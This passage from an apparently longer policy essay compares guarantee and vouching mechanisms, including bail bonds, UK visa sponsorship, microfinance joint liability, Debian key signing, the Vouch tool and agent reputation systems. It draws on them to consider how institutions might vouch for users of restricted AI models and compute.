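Many universities have done much the same. NDTV's *UK Colleges Restrict Entries From Pakistan, Bangladesh Citing Visa Misuse* (2025) reports that at least nine had suspended or restricted recruitment from Pakistan and Bangladesh by December 2025, before the stricter thresholds took effect. At London Metropolitan University, Bangladeshis accounted for 60 per cent of visa refusals. During 2026, the number of universities that had stopped recruiting in Pakistan altogether reached about 15. The vice-chancellor of the University of the West of Scotland said that some universities had stopped recruiting from certain areas to keep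 their refusal rates below 5 per cent, according to Ehigiator.

Universities have also cancelled offers. The Indian Express' *UK visa rules cause decline in foreign students* reports a Financial Times analysis of government data, which found that applicants or their universities withdrew 10.5 per cent of all study visa applications in the first half of 2026, up from 2.3 per cent a year earlier. For Pakistanis the share rose from 3 to 40.9 per cent, and for Nigerians from 4.5 to 22.7 per cent. Applications can be withdrawn for other reasons, but universities told the newspaper that cancelled offers were the main cause. Universities have a reason to cancel because, under UKVI guidance, an application does not count towards their refusal rate if they withdraw sponsorship before an official decides it.

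Some universities have instead tried to judge individuals more carefully. In a survey by BUILA, an association of university staff who work on international recruitment, 58 per cent of universities had strengthened their credibility checks or interviews, and about a third had restricted recruitment in certain markets. BUILA's *International student numbers drop ahead of tougher visa rules* reports that 60 per cent still saw more refusals than usual in the January intake. Better interviews may not help much if universities and visa officials disagree about which applicants are genuine students.

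The government has a reason to make universities share the risk. Universities earn fees from foreign students and might otherwise accept doubtful applicants, and the Home Office says some people use student visas to settle or claim asylum. But the penalty depends on a group's average and on decisions the university doesn't make. Bond dealers in New Haven could charge each client a different price and lost money only when a particular client fled. A university can ask a student from Pakistan for a higher deposit, but the deposit will not protect its licence if an official refuses the visa.

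Revoking a licence also punishes students who have done nothing wrong. Ali (2026), a solicitor, reports that the Bloomsbury Institute lost its licence on 5 August 2026 after failing even the older, more lenient thresholds. UKCISA's *Student sponsor compliance and licences* (2026) explains that UKVI normally shortens the permission of students already in Britain to 60 days and refuses applications that are still pending. Students who want to keep studying in Britain need a new sponsor and a new visa application. Students are not guaranteed a refund of their fees.

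### Vouching for someone who uses AI

Some employers already choose which of their staff get access to restricted models, and a university could similarly vouch for its researchers. Such a guarantor is most useful when it knows the person, can influence them and will learn of a breach. Most employers meet the first two conditions with long-standing staff. A laboratory head who has worked with a biologist for five years knows what she studies and can take away her projects if she breaks the rules. A company that hired a remote contractor last week knows little beyond what his documents show, so its guarantee adds little screening to an identity check.

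Such knowledge may still be useful for AI, despite the South African result. The lender could look up applicants' credit histories, but AI developers have no comparable shared record of how people have used models, so the laboratory head may be able to tell a developer something it could not find out for itself. Bryan and colleagues expect that results may differ where lenders lack a good credit bureau.

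Enforcement is likely to work best on careless users. A reminder from a manager may stop an employee from lending his account to a friend, but it won't stop staff at Northmoor, whose managers want them to break into hospitals. In that case the employer should not be the only guarantor.

An employer also has to find out what went wrong. A court knows on the day whether Daniel has appeared, and a lender knows when a payment is late. But if an employee uses a model to plan an attack, the developer may have the only record, and the employer can't act unless the developer shares it. The developer could have a person review the evidence and then tell the employer only what it needs to know, which would give honest researchers some privacy.

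Bail bonds are less reassuring as a model for AI guarantees than their results suggest, because their greatest advantage is in recovering people who have already fled. A bond dealer can largely repair a missed court date by bringing the defendant back within a few months, but an employer acting as guarantor cannot retrieve medical records after an employee has published them. A guarantee for AI use therefore depends more on preventing harm, and bonds did no better than cash bail at preventing missed court dates.

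The student visa system shows what a developer should avoid when it decides how to penalise a guarantor. Suppose a university vouches for 400 researchers, and the developer suspends the whole university if its monitoring flags more than 1 per cent of them in a year. If the monitoring wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest users, it will flag about

400 × 0.02 = 8

researchers, twice the limit, even if nobody has done anything wrong. The university could protect itself by refusing to vouch for virologists, whose normal work looks suspicious, or for nationalities that it expects the developer to distrust. It would have less reason to do this if the developer counted only confirmed misuse and asked whether the university had been careless. The developer could also suspend the person responsible before it cut off everyone else.

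Independent researchers and people between jobs may have nobody to vouch for them, like defendants without a relative who owns a house. A developer could let them prove their competence through published work, or ask a professional body to act as their guarantor.

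## Groups answerable for each member

People who have no outside guarantor can sometimes guarantee one another. Medieval England made this compulsory for most men through a system called frankpledge. Each man belonged to a tithing, a group that often had ten members but could include a whole village. If a member was accused of a crime and fled, the others had to produce him or pay a fine. The Crown relied on this system because it had few other ways to catch offenders.

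*Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (Dillbary and Miceli, 2023) explains that the size of the fine was a persistent problem. In the 12th century a tithing usually paid half a mark, or 80 pence, when a member escaped, which was so heavy that sheriffs sometimes waited a year or more to collect it. By 1285 half a mark was worth much less, too little to make people hunt down a neighbour they often sympathised with. Each member's share of a fixed fine also shrinks as the group grows, from 8 pence among ten men to less than a halfpenny among 200.

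Many members could not pay even a modest fine. The tithing's leaders, known as chief pledges, were usually richer and had to pay when the others couldn't, so they had the strongest reason to find the offender. Some also paid their lord to remove a man from the tithing, presumably because they expected trouble from him.

### How joint liability is meant to work

The best modern evidence on joint liability comes from small loans to poor people. Lenders such as Bangladesh's Grameen Bank made the practice famous by lending to small groups whose members had no collateral and were responsible for one another's debts.

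Joint liability is supposed to improve repayment from the moment the group forms, because members choose one another. Ghatak (1999) is a standard source for this theory. Suppose borrowers pair up, each owes $100, and each must cover her partner's debt if the partner's business fails and her own succeeds. Careful borrowers fail 5 per cent of the time and reckless ones 20 per cent. A careful borrower who has a careful partner instead of a reckless one saves an average of

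0.95 × (0.20 − 0.05) × $100 ≈ $14.

A reckless borrower saves only $12 from the same change, because her business fails more often, leaving her unable to pay for anyone else. She cannot offer a careful borrower enough to make up for the extra risk, so careful borrowers pair up with each other.

After the lender pays out the loans, members have a reason to watch how the others use the money and to discourage risky plans. When a payment is due, they can press a reluctant member in ways a bank can't, such as by refusing to help her in future.

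### When one default causes five

Joint liability can also reduce repayment. *Group Lending, Repayment Incentives and Social Collateral* (Besley and Coate, 1995) shows that a borrower who would have repaid her own loan may default if she also has to cover too much of the group's debt.

Suppose five borrowers owe $100 each, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being unable to pay. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them fails is

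1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41,

so about 41 per cent of groups will face at least one default. The lender gives nobody another loan unless it receives the full $500.

| Borrowers who fail | Chance | What each of the others must pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | $100 |
| One | 33% | $125 |
| Two | 7% | $167 |
| Three or more | 1% | At least $250 |

If the next loan is worth $150 to each borrower, the others will cover one failure but not two. If two or more fail, the rest keep their money and the lender loses all $500. This happens in about 8 per cent of groups, so under joint liability the lender loses an average of $41 per group. With individual loans it would lose slightly more, $50, because on average one borrower would fail in every two groups.

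If the next loan is worth only $120, the others won't pay $125 each to cover even one failure. The lender then loses $500 in 41 per cent of groups, an average of $205 per group, although every borrower who could pay her own $100 would have done so under an individual loan. Social pressure can reverse this. If each borrower would pay up to $40 more to avoid her neighbours' anger, she will pay the $125.

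Independence matters too. If a flood ruins all five businesses at once, nobody is left to pay and joint liability achieves nothing.

Some evidence suggests that borrowers do default in this way. *Group versus individual liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) describes a study of India after a Muslim organisation issued a fatwa against repaying microfinance loans. People who had borrowed through several groups tended to default in the groups with more Muslims, where they would have had to cover more unpaid debt. Either all of the debt or none of it was repaid in 80 per cent of groups, but in only 20 per cent of neighbourhoods. Peer pressure could explain some of this, but it should have affected neighbourhoods as well as groups.

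Close friendships may help repayment less than lenders hope. Ahlin and Townsend (2007), in *Using Repayment Data to Test Across Models of Joint Liability Lending*, found that groups whose members shared more with each other repaid less reliably. This may be because friends find it harder to punish each other. Repayment was better where a defaulter was likely to lose access to loans throughout the village.

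### Removing joint liability in the Philippines

Giné and Karlan worked with the Green Bank of Caraga to learn whether joint liability itself improves repayment. The bank lent to women with small businesses, who belonged to groups of five and met every week at local centres. If one woman missed a payment, her group had to cover it, and if the group could not, the rest of the centre was responsible.

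Between August 2004 and May 2005, the bank randomly chose 80 of its 169 centres on the island of Leyte and told their members that they no longer had to repay one another's loans. The researchers often saw members clap at the news. The bank also moved the groups' shared savings into personal accounts, but members still met weekly and repaid in front of the others.

Over nearly three years, women already borrowing when the experiment began repaid about as well in the changed centres as in the others. The results make it unlikely that the change raised the share of a loan still unpaid at its due date by more than about 0.1 percentage points. These women had joined under joint liability, so their groups might already have excluded unreliable borrowers. But women who joined after the change did not default significantly more often either.

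The change did affect who joined. Converted centres, which averaged 15 active borrowers, had about three more than they would otherwise have had, and they were less likely to close. Existing members brought in people they knew well, perhaps because they no longer feared having to press a friend for money. The newcomers also reported difficulty repaying less often than newcomers to centres with joint liability, which suggests that some reliable borrowers had stayed away because they didn't want to pay for others. But the average loan shrank, so the bank did not lend significantly more in total.

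Joint liability made members watch each other more. After the bank removed it, they knew less about how many payments the others had missed. The extra monitoring made no measurable difference to repayment on average, but women with weak social ties defaulted more after the change. The others may have kept paying to protect their reputations, since their neighbours could still see who paid each week.

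The second experiment took place in new lending areas, where borrowers knew the terms before they joined. Giné and Karlan randomly assigned 124 communities to joint liability, individual liability, or joint liability for the first loan and individual liability after that. Repayment was again similar under all three. However, the bank opened centres in only 68 of the communities, partly because its staff worried about defaults and safety in some places. Staff were about 17 percentage points less likely to open a centre under the mixed terms than under joint liability, though the evidence for this difference is fairly weak. If staff avoided places where they expected individual borrowers to default, the repayment figures make individual liability look safer than it would be if the bank offered it everywhere.

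### Group and individual loans in Mongolia

Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues (2015), in *The Impacts of Microfinance*, studied both whether joint liability helps borrowers and whether they repay. Their experiment in rural Mongolia offered women group loans in some villages, individual loans in others, and neither in a third set.

Repayment rates did not differ between the two kinds of loan. But access to group loans led more women to run businesses and increased their households' spending on food, while individual loans had no significant effect on poverty. An earlier version, *Group Lending or Individual Lending* (2011), reports that the likelihood of owning a business rose by 10 per cent more among households offered group loans than in villages without the programme. Group loans did not increase household income or total working hours.

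Attanasio (2014), in the trial's public registry entry, suggests that joint liability may have discouraged women from spending their loans on things other than investment. Group borrowers became less likely to give money to friends and relatives, while individual borrowers became more likely to. A woman may find it easier to refuse a relative who asks for money when her neighbours are liable for her debts.

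Individual borrowers in Mongolia had to provide collateral and repaid at a bank branch, whereas Green Bank in the Philippines required no collateral and kept its weekly public meetings. The collateral in Mongolia and the meetings in the Philippines could each have improved repayment on individual loans and hidden a benefit of joint liability. Both experiments therefore show that lenders can manage without joint liability if they have other ways to secure repayment, but neither shows what would happen if a lender had no other way.

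Giné and Karlan also mention an Indian lender whose customers missed fewer payments after it switched from individual to joint liability. The lender changed its interest rate, instalments and method of payment at the same time, so joint liability may not have been the cause.

### Laboratories that share computing power

A compute provider could apply the same idea to several small laboratories or start-ups that no established institution will guarantee. Suppose five biotechnology start-ups share an allocation worth $10 million a year, $2 million to each. The provider withdraws the whole allocation if any of them misuses its share.

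The start-ups would have good reason to choose their partners carefully. Their founders may have worked together or know each other's scientists. They would probably refuse Northmoor, the fictional firm that plans to break into hospitals, because nobody has heard of it, but they might refuse an honest newcomer for the same reason.

The start-ups would find it much harder to watch one another, because they may be competitors and won't want to share their code or research plans. Even the Philippine borrowers, who met every week, could correctly describe another member's business only about half the time, and were wrong about whether she had missed a payment about a quarter of the time. Misuse of computing power is less visible than a missed payment, because the same biological model could help design a medicine or a toxin.

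The provider may therefore depend on the other members to report misuse. Suppose one start-up discovers that a partner has misused the chips, and the provider has a 20 per cent chance of finding out by itself. Reporting the partner costs the honest start-up its $2 million share for certain. Staying silent costs it an average of only

0.20 × $2 million = $400,000.

In *The Case Against Collective Liability*, Dillbary (2021) warns that collective punishment can encourage people who know the culprit to stay quiet, lie or agree on a false story. Frankpledge handled this better in principle, because a tithing could avoid the fine by producing the offender. A provider could similarly let any member that promptly reports misuse keep its share. The provider would need to investigate before punishing anyone, since a competitor might make a false report.

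Joint liability can also weaken each member's own reason to behave. If each start-up has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing the allocation for everyone, the chance that at least one of the other four will do so is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

A start-up tempted to misuse the chips would therefore lose its share about a third of the time even if it never misused them. By behaving well, it would protect an average of only $1.3 million, instead of the $2 million it would protect if each member answered only for itself. In experiments by Dillbary and Metcalf, participants considered whether the harm would happen without them, and group liability produced the behaviour it was meant to discourage.

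The size of the harm is another difference. A group of borrowers can sometimes cover a $100 default by paying $25 each, but the start-ups could not undo a $500 million disaster by giving up computing power worth $10 million. A start-up that expects to gain $20 million from misuse will not be deterred by losing its own $2 million share, and may not care about its partners' $8 million. In that case, joint liability helps only if the partners discover the plan in time to stop it.

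Members with unequal shares may not want to stay together either. Armendariz and Morduch report in *Microfinance Beyond Group Lending* that Grameen and Bolivia's BancoSol stopped using group lending for their wealthier and most established borrowers. A laboratory with $6 million of the allocation would have more to lose from a partner's mistake than one with $500,000, and would probably prefer its own contract. If the most reliable laboratories left, the remaining group would be riskier.

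The Philippine results suggest a milder arrangement, in which the start-ups could meet regularly with the provider and explain any unusual use of the chips, but each would answer only for its own conduct. They could share confidential details with the provider alone. Members would still have their reputations to protect, but they would not lose computing power for reporting a partner. The provider would probably have to do more of the checking itself. In the new Philippine lending areas, bank staff spent about an hour and a half more per week collecting repayments at each centre with individual liability.

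## Vouching among strangers online

The founders of five biotechnology start-ups can at least meet before they agree to answer for each other, but members of an online group may know one another only by username, and one person may control many of the accounts. Whoever ran the fake accounts used to copy Claude, for example, could have had thousands of them vouch for each one.

### Why more vouchers don't help

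John Douceur of Microsoft Research argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large network cannot realistically prevent one participant from posing as many unless a trusted authority certifies that each identity belongs to a different participant. Suppose an online forum has no such authority and admits anyone who has three members to vouch for them. An attacker who gets three accounts into the forum can use them to admit as many more as he likes. If the forum requires 100 members to vouch, he needs 100 accounts to start with, but after that he can still add as many as he likes.

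The forum could make the first accounts harder to create by giving each applicant a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. But honest applicants must be able to solve it too, perhaps on an old phone. An attacker whose computer is 200 times as powerful can solve 200 puzzles in the same time. The forum would also have to test everyone at once, or the attacker could pass the test repeatedly with the same computer. Douceur concluded that no large system could meet these conditions in practice.

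Some systems rely on an authority implicitly. A network that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on the organisations that allocate those addresses, and a change in their rules can weaken the network's security. Certifying identities also takes a lot of work. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one certificate. In practice, someone has to check by hand or in person, and the authority must find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

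### Debian's signed keys

Debian is a volunteer project that produces a free operating system. Its developers digitally sign the software they upload, and Debian checks each signature with the developer's public key. If Debian accepted a key from an impostor, the impostor could put malicious code on many computers.

Debian normally requires anyone applying to become a full developer to have their public key signed by at least two existing developers. Each developer meets the applicant, often at a conference, compares their face with a government ID, and notes the key's fingerprint, a short code that identifies it. By signing, the developer attests that the key belongs to the person named on the ID, but not that the person is honest or a good programmer. Debian assesses honesty and skill separately by asking for a recommendation from a developer and examining the applicant's work and knowledge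 of the project's rules.

Debian's "web of trust" therefore depends on authorities. Governments make it fairly hard to obtain passports in several names, and Debian's own officials decide which keys to accept. An attacker could create 1,000 keys and use them to sign each other, but none would have a signature from a Debian developer.

A developer who signs carelessly loses no money and does not automatically lose any rights, though colleagues may stop trusting their signatures. At Debian's 2006 conference in Mexico, the developer Martin Krafft tested how careful people were by showing an identity card from the Transnational Republic, which is not a country, and some developers accepted it. The card had his real name on it, but a criminal might have used the same method to gain a false identity.

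Developers can revoke a signature they regret, and owners can revoke a stolen key. Debian can also remove a key from its official collection, the keyring. Debian then rejects any upload signed with that key, no matter how many developers have vouched for it.

### Vouch

Open-source projects also receive contributions from people who never become members. Mitchell Hashimoto's *Vouch* (2026) is a tool for deciding which of these people may contribute. Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, explains that writing a plausible contribution used to take enough effort to discourage most unqualified people. AI tools have removed much of this effort, so maintainers now have to read many contributions that look reasonable but are worthless.

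Suppose a programmer called Ines wants to fix a bug in a project that uses Vouch. When she submits her change on the code-hosting site GitHub, Vouch checks whether her username is on the project's list. If nobody has vouched for her, it can close her submission automatically. To get on the list, she has to persuade one of the project's trusted collaborators to write "vouch" in a comment.

A vouch means that someone connected with the project thinks a person is worth hearing from. It doesn't confirm the person's legal name, and no passport is required. In *Vouch*, Willison quotes Hashimoto as saying that he leaves the criteria to each project because "I'm not the value police for the world".

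Vouch stops the chain that Douceur described, because getting onto the list does not give Ines the right to vouch for others. By default, only people with a recognised role in the project can do that, and Hashimoto later let projects keep a separate list of who may vouch. A thousand fake accounts therefore could not admit one another.

Hashimoto's description includes no penalty for vouching carelessly. A project could take away the person's right to vouch, but it would need a record of who had vouched for whom. The list has no separate field for this, so someone might have to search old comments. A collaborator can withdraw trust from Ines by removing her name from the list, which makes her a stranger again, or by "denouncing" her, which marks her as someone to block.

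Projects can also use each other's lists, as It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* reported at the launch. Ines would then not have to introduce herself again at every project. But if one project admits a bad contributor, projects that use its list may admit them too, and a collaborator who denounces Ines after a personal quarrel could get her blocked elsewhere.

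In *Show HN*, a programmer called rosslazer describes extending this with an index that collects every Vouch list on GitHub and scores each user. Vouches count for more if they come from projects with more stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The programmer's next step was to let Vouch use the scores to approve contributors automatically. This could bring back the Sybil problem, because someone with enough fake accounts could create projects, give them stars and have each project vouch for the others' contributors.

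There is some evidence of interest in Vouch, but little evidence of how well it works. Within 11 days of Hashimoto creating its GitHub page, Vouch had 3,024 stars and people had copied its code 45 times. He called it experimental and said the Ghostty project used it. He did not report how many worthless submissions it had prevented or how many good programmers had given up because they knew nobody to ask.

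### Ratings for AI agents

The problem is even harder for AI agents that buy services from one another, because they may deal with thousands of strangers and pay them without asking a person. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents and publishing ratings of them on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Anyone can register an agent or rate one.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the registries on three blockchains from their launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents, but most registrations were placeholders. Only 3 per cent of the agents on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service.

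The registries do not let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can open another wallet, the blockchain equivalent of an account, and rate them from there. A new wallet needs a little money to pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues therefore traced who had first sent money to each reviewer and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source. They then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings to see what was left.

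| Blockchain | Rated agents | Reviewers flagged | Ratings from flagged reviewers | Rated agents left with no ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 1,559 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 4,310 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 28,592 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

Across the three blockchains, 28,425 of the 34,461 rated agents (about 82 per cent) lost every rating. The share was lower on Ethereum because flagged reviewers had written less than half of the ratings there.

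A shared source of money doesn't prove that one person controls the wallets. An employer might fund several staff, and an exchange might send many unrelated customers their first coins from the same wallet, so the percentages may be too high. But some groups of wallets behaved in ways that are hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through the same contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them did nothing else. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, and 73 per cent of them were exactly 70.

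On each blockchain, at least 98.7 per cent of the ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task to show that the reviewer had used the agent. On Base, 92.6 per cent of the ratings from reviewers who claimed to have paid came from flagged accounts, the same share as for ratings without evidence. The registry does not verify these claims, so a fraudster can make one up.

A single rating can also do extraordinary damage, because the registry's built-in summary takes a plain average and allows almost any number as a score. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One more rating of

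−1,552 × 99.9 ≈ −155,000

would reduce its average to zero. Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would stop this particular trick but not the use of many small ones. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 could still reach 90 with ten false scores of 100. At the median cost of $0.0027 per rating on Base, they would cost less than three cents.

ERC-8004's designers warned about Sybil attacks and expected users to choose which reviewers to trust, with help from other companies' systems for rating reviewers. This is a reasonable defence of the standard, but Xiong and colleagues found that those systems did not yet exist. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring proof of a real transaction, among other changes. These would make manipulation more expensive, though a fraudster could still create real transactions by making payments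 among his own agents.

### Limiting how much trust can flow

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) aims to limit the losses from false identities without having to detect them. Each agent can extend a limited amount of trust to another, measured in the same currency as payments. A buyer can pay a seller only if the chains of trust between them have enough unused capacity for the payment, which can be split among several chains.

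Suppose five honest members each extend 20 units of trust to agents that, unknown to them, belong to the same fraudster. He creates 1,000 more identities and has them extend a million units to each other. This doesn't help him, because every payment from an honest buyer must still cross one of the five links from the honest members. All his identities together can therefore put at most

5 × 20 = 100 units

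of honest buyers' money at risk at any one time. A simpler system that allowed payments of up to 100 units to each well-rated agent would let him put 100,000 units at risk.

If one buyer pays 60 units to a false seller, the system reserves that much trust until the buyer reports on the service. Until then, all other users combined can send the fraudster's agents only 40 units. If the buyer reports fraud, the reserved trust disappears permanently and the limit stays at 40.

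Zhang and colleagues tested this by attaching up to 10,000 false identities to a network based on real Ethereum transactions. The amount at risk did not increase, but under two other systems, which counted positive ratings or the value of reported transactions, it rose in proportion to the number of false identities. The limit follows from the mathematics, and the test confirms that the software enforces it.

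Fraudsters can also pose as buyers and give honest sellers bad reports to destroy trust between honest agents. AgentValve limits the damage because they must first earn trust by paying honest agents. If a chain can have at most six links, a fraudster can destroy at most $50 of trust between honest agents for every $10 paid this way. Fraudsters can still reserve other people's trust for a while without destroying it, which may prevent honest buyers from using it.

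### Newcomers without connections

An unknown honest seller starts with no incoming trust, just like a false one. AgentValve lets new sellers buy trust from a few agents that it treats as honest from the start. A seller pays a non-refundable $50 fee for $50 of trust. A fraudster would have to pay $50,000 to do this for 1,000 identities, but an honest seller must also pay $50 for her one identity. At a profit of 10 per cent, she would have to sell ten $50 services to recover the fee.

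Having a few connections may not be enough either. In the network based on Ethereum transactions, Zhang and colleagues tried to send 100 payments, each worth about $12 or less. For 44 of them, the network did not have enough trust between the buyer and seller by any route. Only 50 payments went through, even with the loosest limits on routes that they report. Nearly all payments succeeded in denser artificial networks, where every agent extended trust to six others. Zhang and colleagues expect the problem to ease as the market grows, but growth will help a newcomer only after somebody trusts her.

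Debian and Vouch both disadvantage newcomers who lack contacts. A Debian applicant who lives far from any developer may have to travel to get a key signed, and Ines may be an excellent programmer but know no one in the project who could vouch for her.

### When an honest member is deceived or bribed

AgentValve's limit depends on how much trust honest members give the fraudster, and he can persuade them to give more. Suppose his agent provides good service for the buyer's 60 units. The buyer reports that she is satisfied, so the system releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link from her, worth another 60, which raises the fraudster's limit from 100 to 160 units. He can repeat this until the limit is high enough to make cheating worthwhile.

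He can also take the same 100 units several times if buyers don't notice the fraud quickly. If a buyer doesn't report the fraud before the deadline, the system restores the trust as if nothing had gone wrong. If this happens four times, the losses reach 400 units, even though no more than 100 were ever at risk at once. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest different deadlines for different services.

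Bribing a well-connected member could be even more effective. Suppose one of the five members who extended 20 units is called Boris, and other honest members trust him with 500. If Boris starts working for the fraudster, his own 20 units no longer matter, but the 500 that others extend to him do. The new limit is

100 − 20 + 500 = 580 units.

The mathematics still holds, but Boris now counts as one of the fraudster's accomplices in it. Other members can protect themselves by limiting how much they trust any one person, but this also makes it harder for Boris to introduce honest newcomers.

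A compute provider could use similar limits by letting established laboratories sponsor others for a fixed number of chip-hours. If Northmoor, the fictional firm that plans to break into hospitals, then created 50 shell companies to sponsor each other, it would gain no extra computing power. These limits could work well against misuse that needs a lot of chips, but they would do much less to protect a restricted model if one sponsored account were enough to break into a hospital.

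## What a guarantor can lose compared with the harm

A laboratory that sponsors a dishonest firm may lose some of its chip-hours, while a hospital that the firm hacks may lose millions of dollars. Whether this mismatch matters depends on whether the stake is meant to give the guarantor a reason to refuse dangerous applicants or to compensate victims. Compensating victims usually takes far more money.

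### Deterrence and compensation

Suppose a guarantor posts a $100,000 bond, which a model developer will keep if it proves that the applicant misused the model. The developer manages to prove half of all cases. A criminal offers the guarantor $60,000 to sign for him. The guarantor's average loss is

0.5 × $100,000 = $50,000,

so signing leaves him $10,000 better off on average. As in the earlier formula for deterrence, the stake multiplied by the chance of losing it must exceed the gain, so the bond would have to be more than $120,000. If the developer could prove only 5 per cent of cases, it would have to exceed $1.2 million.

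If the misuse causes a loss of $1 billion, the $100,000 bond covers 0.01 per cent of it, and only when the developer proves the case. A bond of $125,000 would make the bribe unprofitable but do almost nothing more for the victims. This shortfall matters because deterrence doesn't always work. Honest guarantors also make mistakes, and a bond cannot deter someone who doesn't know that an applicant is dangerous.

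A stake can fail to deter a guarantor who expects to escape detection or who can't pay. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan observe that economists had treated these as the same problem, and propose separating them. The distinction is useful here because the remedies differ. A developer can make up for poor detection by demanding a larger bond, as long as the guarantor has the money. If the guarantor has only $100,000, the developer must instead prove more than 60 per cent of cases for the expected loss to exceed the $60,000 bribe, which is difficult when victims often can't tell whose agent attacked them.

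### Why a poor guarantor may not bother to check

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000, who will treat a possible $100,000 judgment exactly like a possible $30,000 one because he would lose everything he has either way.

The same reasoning applies to a guarantor who takes no bribes but has to decide how carefully to examine an applicant. Suppose a thorough check costs $20,000 and cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The average benefit to everyone is

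(0.01 − 0.001) × $100 million = $900,000,

or 45 times the cost. But a guarantor with only $1 million to lose saves an average of

0.009 × $1 million = $9,000,

so it doesn't do the check. It would need at least

$20,000 ÷ 0.009 ≈ $2.2 million

at stake before the check was worth its while. That is only about 2 per cent of the possible harm, so a stake can encourage care long before it is large enough to compensate anyone. The calculation assumes that the guarantor always pays when harm occurs. If it pays only half the time, it needs $4.4 million at stake.

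A guarantor with few assets may also sign for too many people. Without the check, the $1 million guarantor expects to lose 1 per cent of $1 million, or $10,000, on each applicant, so it will accept a $15,000 fee to sign even though the average harm to others is $1 million per applicant. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear power station capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

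Shavell finds that the problem is less severe if a party that takes proper care owes nothing. Suppose the $20,000 check only halves the risk of harm, from 1 to 0.5 per cent. A guarantor that must pay for every harm will check only if it has at least $4 million to lose. If a proper check releases it from liability, $2 million is enough, because checking removes the whole 1 per cent risk of having to pay. Under this rule, the developer would have to define a proper check and be able to tell afterwards whether the guarantor had done one. Victims would also get nothing from the guarantor if harm occurred despite a proper check.

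### The same bond for a student and a large company

A $100,000 bond that would ruin a student is trivial to a large company. The company may largely ignore an average loss of $50,000 if it expects to earn $5 million from working with the applicant, and the manager who signs doesn't pay the bond personally. The student probably can't post the bond, and if he borrowed the money, he might refuse to sign even for a friend he had good reason to trust. A flat bond therefore favours applicants with rich sponsors, whether or not those sponsors know them well.

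Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, analyses a related rule, under which only people with enough assets may take part in a risky activity. The rule keeps out people who have little reason to be careful, but also poorer people whose activity is worth more than the harm it is likely to cause. In his model, the best asset requirement is always lower than the full harm, because someone whose assets fall just short of the harm already has nearly the right incentives, and excluding him does more damage than good.

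A developer could instead make the bond a percentage of each guarantor's wealth. The table compares a flat $100,000 bond with one set at 1 per cent of wealth, again assuming that the developer proves half of all cases.

| Guarantor | Wealth | Flat bond as a share of wealth | Scaled bond | Average loss from scaled bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | $20,000 | 500% | $200 | $100 |
| Small laboratory | $5 million | 2% | $50,000 | $25,000 |
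| Large company | $10 billion | 0.001% | $100 million | $50 million |

The scaled bond lets the student sign and makes the company take its guarantee seriously. But a criminal could offer a poor guarantor the same $60,000 as a rich one, and neither the student nor the small laboratory would lose enough to turn it down. Criminals would therefore have a reason to look for poor guarantors. Rich guarantors could reduce their bonds by signing through a subsidiary with few assets, so the developer would need to know who owned the company that signed.

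### Access, common funds and insurance

Guarantors can stake their own access to a model, which requires no cash. Suppose a laboratory earns $3 million a year from work that depends on a restricted model. If a proven case brings a one-year suspension and the developer proves half of all cases, the laboratory loses an average of $1.5 million per case, far more than the bribe. A student whose thesis depends on the model also has something to lose. The threat is much weaker if a competitor sells an equally good model, and a developer may hesitate to suspend a customer that pays it millions. Suspension also does not compensate the victims.

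A common fund can pay victims when a single guarantor can't. If 1,000 guarantors each contributed $10,000 a year, the fund would receive $10 million a year and take ten years to collect enough for one $100 million harm. Shavell mentions a similar fund for road accidents in New Jersey, to which car insurers contribute. But a careless guarantor pays no more than a careful one unless the fund adjusts contributions to each guarantor's record, which would contain little evidence about very rare harms.

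The US nuclear industry combines insurance with shared liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large power reactor must buy private insurance, currently about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large power reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. The operators therefore have a financial interest in each other's safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded an institute that inspects their plants.

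But their contributions depend on how many reactors they have, not on who caused the accident. The Act also limits the industry's liability to the total available, so if the damage exceeded that total, victims would depend on Congress for the rest. A similar scheme for AI would be easiest to organise among a few large developers or compute providers. The government licenses every reactor and knows where it is, whereas people who vouch for AI users could be numerous and change from month to month. Like members of a lending group, they might also resent paying for strangers' mistakes.

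Compulsory insurance could give a poor guarantor the incentive that it lacks. Suppose the guarantor with $1 million has to insure against the full $100 million harm, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. A guarantor that skips the $20,000 check would pay

0.01 × $100 million = $1 million,

while one that does it would pay $100,000. The check now saves the guarantor $900,000 in premiums, which equals its full benefit to everyone.

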